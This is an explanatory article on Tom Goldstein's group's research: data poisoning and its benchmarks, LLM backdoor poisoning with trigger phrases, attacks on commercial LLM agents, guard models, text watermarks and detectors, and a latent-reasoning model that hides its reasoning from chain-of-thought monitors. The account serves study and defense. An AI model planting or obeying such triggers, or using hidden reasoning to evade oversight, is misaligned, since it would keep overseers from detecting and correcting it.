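These experiments used small datasets, and some used outdated networks and training methods. The most thorough criticism came from Goldstein's own group. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced several published attacks, including both of the group's, then changed one condition at a time.

Under roughly the original conditions, the 2018 attack succeeded 92% of the time and the 2019 attack 88%. These rates fell to 51% and 19% in a test that included randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a routine step in practice. Both rates were below 20% when the victim used a network design the attacker had not prepared for. Mirroring the target image reduced the 2018 attack's success rate to 7%, which suggests the attack would rarely work on a physical object seen from changing angles. Some "clean"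 poisoned images also had visible distortions that a human checker might notice.

The team then built a standard benchmark that permitted smaller changes and chose targets at random. The two attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images.

*Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a paper by outside researchers, described other weaknesses in the 2019 attack, calling it very slow and inherently flawed. It offered a replacement whose success rate was about 50% higher on some networks.

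The group also answered the objection with stronger attacks. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch. The group's later method, Witches' Brew, had success rates of 26% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 32% on a harder set of images. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the published attacks posed no practical threat but that some recent ones gave cause for concern. That seems fair, since success rates against networks trained from scratch ranged from 0% to 44% in the benchmark, with Bullseye Polytope achieving the highest rate on the harder images.

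They also rejected the field's usual measure of an attacker's effort, the percentage of the training data that is poisoned. The attacks' success varied with the size of the dataset even when the percentage stayed at 1%, so the percentage alone was a poor measure of the danger.

### The DARPA project

The four-year, $3.1 million DARPA project, which Goldstein began leading in 2020, covered both kinds of attack. It was part of a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which also helped fund the free training method and the poisoning benchmark. According to Herd, Goldstein's partners were John Dickerson, Furong Huang, Abhinav Shrivastava and David Jacobs at Maryland, and Jonathan Katz of George Mason University.

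The project aimed to improve practical defenses against adversarial examples and poisoning, build defenses with mathematical guarantees against certain attacks, and develop the theory of why systems are vulnerable. The systems it covered included copyright detectors, stock-trading bots, supply-chain software and fake-news detectors. Goldstein said he knew of nobody who had studied the security of machine learning in copyright detection or market trading. That same year, he published a paper with Parsa Saadatpanah and Ali Shafahi on attacking copyright detectors.

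Goldstein has also studied robustness certificates, which can show that no small change to an input will alter a network's answer, but not that the answer is right. His University of Maryland publication list includes two papers on the subject from the same 2020 conference, one on certified defenses against adversarial patches and the other on adversarial examples with "spoofed robustness certificates."

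By 2022 the team had turned to federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model by sending updates to a central server while their owners' data stays on the devices. The updates are computed from that data and can carry information about it. Research at Maryland and elsewhere had found overlooked weaknesses that can expose users' private data, according to the University of Maryland's *Tom Goldstein Named Interim Director of UMD Center for Machine Learning*. The team was working to understand and fix them.

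### Robustness and poisoning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use free adversarial training, mostly as a tool or for comparison. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to train networks for a study of how robust models can help attackers. *SORA* (2026) used it as one of the baselines for a new fast method. Training against one-step attacks takes less computation but can suffer from "catastrophic overfitting," in which a network loses its resistance to stronger attacks. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026.

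Poisoning research has moved to language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

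The result supports the group's earlier doubts about percentages, and it is worrying for developers. If 250 documents are enough, collecting more data from the web only gives an attacker more places to put them. Larger datasets would make attacks harder if the attacker needed a fixed share of the data.

The study by Souly and colleagues does not show that the clean-label attacks would work on language models. Its poisoned documents contained obvious nonsense, which a filter might catch, and the attacker also had to supply the trigger. The attack made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behavior, and a more complex one may need more poisoned documents. They did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect of a different trigger.

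Goldstein's recent work on language models also covers attacks that need no access to training. He co-authored *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025), a study of agents, which combine a language model with tools such as memory and web access. He and his co-authors found that these tools make agents much easier to attack than a model alone. Their attacks on commercial products "require no understanding of machine learning."

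The group's newer defenses put checks around a language model. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses four agents: an orchestrator that checks whether a request looks safe, a responder that answers safe requests, a deflector that turns away the others, and an evaluator that checks the result. The system improves by automatically rewriting the agents' instructions rather than retraining the model.

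*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that checks text against rules the user writes, while most screening models look for a fixed list of harms. A bank, for example, could forbid its chatbot to give investment advice. Goldstein's team, which included researchers from Capital One, reported that DynaGuard detected the standard harms better than fixed-list models did, and that on user-written rules it was competitive with the leading reasoning models of the time but much faster.

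Checks like these are easier to add to a finished product than adversarial training, but do not solve the nested problem of finding and resisting the worst possible attack. Good results on a fixed set of tests may not hold against an attacker who studies the checks and adapts, which is how most early defenses for image classifiers failed.

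## Language models, text watermarks and public statements

The best-known work on language models from Goldstein's group aims to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a detector can find but a reader cannot see. Goldstein was the senior member of the team. The general idea predates the paper. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, explained in a 2022 talk how to watermark text, according to the University of Maryland's *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective*.

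### How the watermark works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random from them. The watermark adds a few steps before each draw:

1. Convert the previous token into a number with a fixed formula, and use that number to start a random number generator.
2. Let the generator pick a fixed share of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, as "green" tokens. The others are "red."
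3. Add a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities and draw the next token.

In January 2023, Goldstein gave MIT Technology Review an example of watermarking, which Human Progress reprinted in *A watermark for chatbots can expose text written by an AI*. After the word "beautiful," "flower" might be green and "orchid" red, so the model would be more likely to write "flower."

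The same previous token always produces the same green list. Anyone who knows the formula can therefore rebuild every list from the text and count the green tokens without access to the model. A company can also keep the formula secret and run the detector itself.

Human writers don't know the lists, so they use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. For a text of T tokens and a green share of γ, the detector computes

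z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of human text should include about 50 green ones, and the denominator of z is 6.12. If the detector counts 110, then z = (110 − 50)/6.12, or 9.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging texts with z above 4, which requires at least 75 green tokens in this example. A human text would score above 4 by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

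This calculation treats each token as an independent trial, which can be wrong when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack," a human-written article that uses the name 30 times would contain 30 green tokens because of one random assignment. To correct for this, the team counts each repeated pair only once.

### Why predictable text carries a weak mark

A simpler version of the watermark banned red tokens completely, so it could damage the text by stopping a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack." Raising the scores of green tokens avoids this. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If a model has many equally good choices, its chance of picking from the green quarter of tokens rises from 25% to 71%. But if "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99.9%, its probability stays above 99%.

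Where the next word is highly predictable, the text stays sensible, but that word adds almost nothing to the watermark. This happens in computer code, fixed formats such as dates, and passages that a model has memorized. People and machines also tend to write the same thing in such places, so any detector has little evidence to tell them apart.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on about 500 passages of 200 tokens for each setting, using a model with 1.3 billion weights. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, the detector found 99.4% of the marked passages at δ = 2 and 73% at δ = 1. A larger δ makes the mark stronger but can distort the writing. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the detector found 98.4% of the marked passages, including all those in the least predictable three-quarters. One passage it missed was a near-copy of a sports article.

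The detector flagged no human text in these runs. However, 500 texts are far too few to confirm an error rate of 3 in 100,000, so that figure depends on the statistical theory.

### What rewriting does to the mark

The watermark's main limit is that rewriting a text replaces marked words with words that are green only by chance. Rewriting also weakens other detectors. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues addressed this problem in a second paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). They argued that a rewrite usually keeps some phrases from the original, so the watermark is fainter but can still be detected if the text is long enough.

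Under the formula for z, halving the excess of green tokens over chance makes the text needed to reach a given z four times as long. If rewriting leaves 35% of the tokens green, when chance predicts 25%, the detector needs about 300 tokens to reach z = 4. If only 30% are green, it needs about 1,200.

When volunteers rewrote marked text to try to remove the watermark, the detector needed about 800 tokens (roughly 600 English words) on average to find it, while wrongly flagging 1 in 100,000 human-written texts. The method could therefore work on an essay but not on a short post. The team also had GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, do the rewriting. Given a random marked text and a random unmarked one of about 200 tokens, the detector still ranked the marked one higher more than 85% of the time, which is too unreliable to support an accusation of cheating. At 600 tokens the figure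 was above 90%, but GPT-3.5 often cut long texts by more than half, and shortening a text removes some of the evidence.

Goldstein's Maryland colleague Soheil Feizi is more skeptical of detection in general. In the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, Feizi argued that nobody can reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a given sentence, because the two kinds of text are so similar. The watermark results are largely consistent with his claim about single sentences. The disagreement is about longer texts, where a watermark has an advantage over ordinary detectors because it does not depend on machines writing differently from people.

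### Binoculars

A watermark helps identify a language model's text only if the company that runs the model adds it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector that works without a watermark. The detector later won Maryland's Invention of the Year award.

The method measures surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a token, so less likely tokens are more surprising. Machine text is usually less surprising than human text. Some earlier detectors relied on this alone, but they fail when the prompt is unusual. For example, the team asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without access to the prompt, a detector gives the answer a high surprise score, because few texts combine those subjects, and classifies it as human writing.

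Binoculars corrects for the subject by using two similar models:

score = average surprise of the actual tokens ÷ average surprise of one model's predictions, as measured by the other

The bottom number estimates how surprising a machine's choices would be at the same points in the text. A strange subject raises both numbers, so it has little effect on their ratio. A human author also makes choices that are unlikely under both models, which raises only the top number. Human texts score about 1 on average, and the detector flags texts that score below 0.901. The capybara passage had an average surprise of 2.20, well above the average for human writing, but it scored 0.73.

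Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%, although the team had not trained it on any ChatGPT text. In a separate collection of answers to varied instructions, it detected 92% of the GPT-3 answers and 89.57% of the GPT-4 answers. The second figure is probably the source of the "almost 90%" that the University of Maryland has quoted. That collection contained only machine text, so it cannot be used to measure how often Binoculars mistakes human writing for machine text.

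The 0.01% rate may also be optimistic for some writers. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by people learning English, whether or not someone had corrected the grammar, so it wrongly flagged about one in 300. Commercial detectors in an earlier study wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of such essays. A school system that checked 100,000 human essays would wrongly accuse about 330 writers at Binoculars' rate for English learners, compared with 10 at a rate of 0.01%.

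Binoculars can misclassify famous texts as machine-written because models have memorized them. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of the 11 famous texts that the team tried were classified as machine-written. In languages that its two models handled poorly, Binoculars rarely mislabeled human text but missed much of the machine text. Hans and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to avoid detection. Their results come from models that are now several generations old and don't show how well the method works on the models of 2026.

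### Watermarks in products and law

Goldstein prefers watermarks to detectors such as Binoculars because watermarks are so unlikely to produce false accusations, but he has acknowledged that they can succeed only if companies such as OpenAI cooperate on a standard. OpenAI had explored a similar method for ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *How ChatGPT Could Embed a 'Watermark' in the Text It Generates*. Google has used its own text watermark, SynthID, in its Gemini chatbot since 2024.

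The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as that is technically feasible. The requirement was originally due to take effect in August 2026. The act does not prescribe the Maryland watermarking method. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave a watermark out.

Researchers still build on the green-list design. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (July 2026) calculates how much a given δ raises the share of green tokens. Its approximation closely matched the rates observed in several language models and could help developers choose δ without trial and error.

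### A model that repeats its layers

Goldstein's other main project on language models is about how they compute. A standard model passes every token through a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. "It seems fundamentally limiting," Goldstein said in Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025). Models usually get around this limit with a chain of thought, writing out steps before they answer and running their layers again for each extra token. Latent reasoning does the extra computation in the model's internal numbers, without writing anything.

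Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that can use some of its layers more than once:

1. Two layers, the "prelude," convert the text into a set of numbers, e.
2. A block of four layers takes e and a random starting state, and produces a new state.
3. The same block takes e and the new state, and repeats the process as many times as needed.
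4. Two final layers, the "coda," turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

Repeating the middle four of the eight layers 32 times gives an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The design resembles gradient descent, which also starts from an arbitrary point, repeats one simple operation and uses the data at every step.

During training, the team varied the number of repetitions at random, averaging about 32, so that the model would work at many depths. To save memory, they computed gradients through only the last eight repetitions. The model has 3.5 billion weights and was trained on about 800 billion tokens of public data, with an emphasis on code and mathematics. Training ran on 4,096 processors of the Frontier supercomputer, mostly in December 2024, using computing time that Bhatele's team had won from the Department of Energy.

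The first two attempts failed. In one, the internal states for all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the repeated state, so 32 repetitions gave no better predictions than one. Rearranging the steps that keep the numbers in range and lowering the learning rate solved both problems.

The table compares the finished model with three versions of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and general knowledge (MMLU, where guessing scores 25%).

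| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Mathematics | Programming | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, 32 repetitions | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 28% | 23% | 31% |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 4% | 13% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-32B, early version | 32 billion | 0.8 trillion | 28% | 18% | 59% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 67% | 10% | 61% |

The early 32-billion-weight version is the most useful comparison because its training took about as much computation as the recurrent model's. The recurrent model matched it in mathematics and beat it in programming with about a ninth of the weights, but had far less factual knowledge. This fits the team's view that repetition helps a model work through a problem, while storing facts takes more weights. But the training data also differed, so the design may not fully explain these results.

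A cleaner test compared the recurrent model with one that had the same training data and number of weights but made only one pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, the recurrent model solved about 10% of the mathematics problems when given worked examples, and the single-pass model solved about 2%. The recurrent model also used far more computation, so the test shows that repetition helps a model of a given size, but not that it is the best use of computing time. Geiping and colleagues acknowledged that they still needed to compare it with standard models and written chains of thought that use equal computation.

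The model can also stop early, once another repetition barely changes its prediction. It took about 3.5 more repetitions on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics, though it had not been trained to vary the number by subject. Early stopping hardly affected its score in a test of conversation (5.56 with early stopping, 5.63 without), and it saves time because every repetition adds delay. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that memory use normally grows with the number of repetitions too. Geiping and colleagues found that they could reuse the same memory across repetitions with little loss, but the delay is harder to avoid.

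Goldstein was still pursuing this approach in February 2026, when he spoke at Columbia University about alternatives to models that reason by producing many tokens. The abstract in Columbia's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2026) lists efficient latent reasoning and new ways of generating output that avoid the slow token-by-token process.

### Can people monitor reasoning without words?

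Developers can check a written chain of thought for signs of deception or other misbehavior, but latent reasoning removes that record. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, calls the harm to monitoring "a significant con" of such designs, at least until researchers have equally good ways to read a model's internal numbers. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the researcher Tomek Korbak described a move to these designs as probably the most worrying threat to such monitoring.

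The main text of Geiping and colleagues' paper does not address monitoring. They present reasoning without words as an advantage because it might allow kinds of thinking that are hard to verbalize, such as spatial reasoning. They found that some of the model's internal states settle at one point, while others circle, often in arithmetic problems, or drift steadily in one direction. These patterns give some information about how the model computes, but a supervisor could not use them to tell what it is planning.

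Other researchers have started to look for readable content. A 30-hour project on Goldstein's model, *latent reasoning interpretability*, translated the intermediate states into tokens, which sometimes changed from a wrong answer to the right one over successive repetitions. This evidence is encouraging but very limited. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two other latent reasoning models at Maryland and agreed that such models are harder for people to monitor.

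### Interviews and the 2023 survey

The watermark brought Goldstein most of his press attention. According to the University of Maryland, his Twitter post about it drew more than 1.3 million views and led to interviews and articles in The New York Times, Wired and Communications of the ACM. The watermark paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Goldstein told the university that watermarking makes detection "much easier and far more accurate."

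In the TWIML AI podcast episode *Watermarking Large Language Models to Fight Plagiarism with Tom Goldstein* (March 20, 2023), Goldstein discussed the political and economic incentives for companies to adopt watermarks. He also talked about image generators that leak their training data. His group had found that Stable Diffusion, a popular generator, sometimes copies training images, and that the text prompts used with such systems contribute to this copying.

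In an April 2025 Quanta article, Goldstein stressed that the recurrent model beat OLMo-7B in mathematics "by a wide margin" despite a shorter training run. Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington, who was not involved in the work, argued in the same article that training on text leads models to reason in ways that people do. He cautioned that a model that reasons without words might develop useless habits.

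Goldstein was also one of four editors of *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a six-question opinion survey of seven researchers. He signed none of the answers, so the opinions are the contributors' own.

One question was why the field had not made progress in understanding deep learning. Kyunghyun Cho, Preetum Nakkiran and Andrew Gordon Wilson disputed the premise. Wilson cited studies of loss landscapes, including work from Goldstein's group, as examples of progress. Zachary Lipton answered that theory had not even caught up with the practice of 2014.

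Cho and Melanie Mitchell both warned that a language model's explanation of its answer may not match the process that produced it. Their warning also applies to the debate over latent reasoning, because a written chain of thought is easier to inspect than internal numbers but may be inaccurate in the same way.
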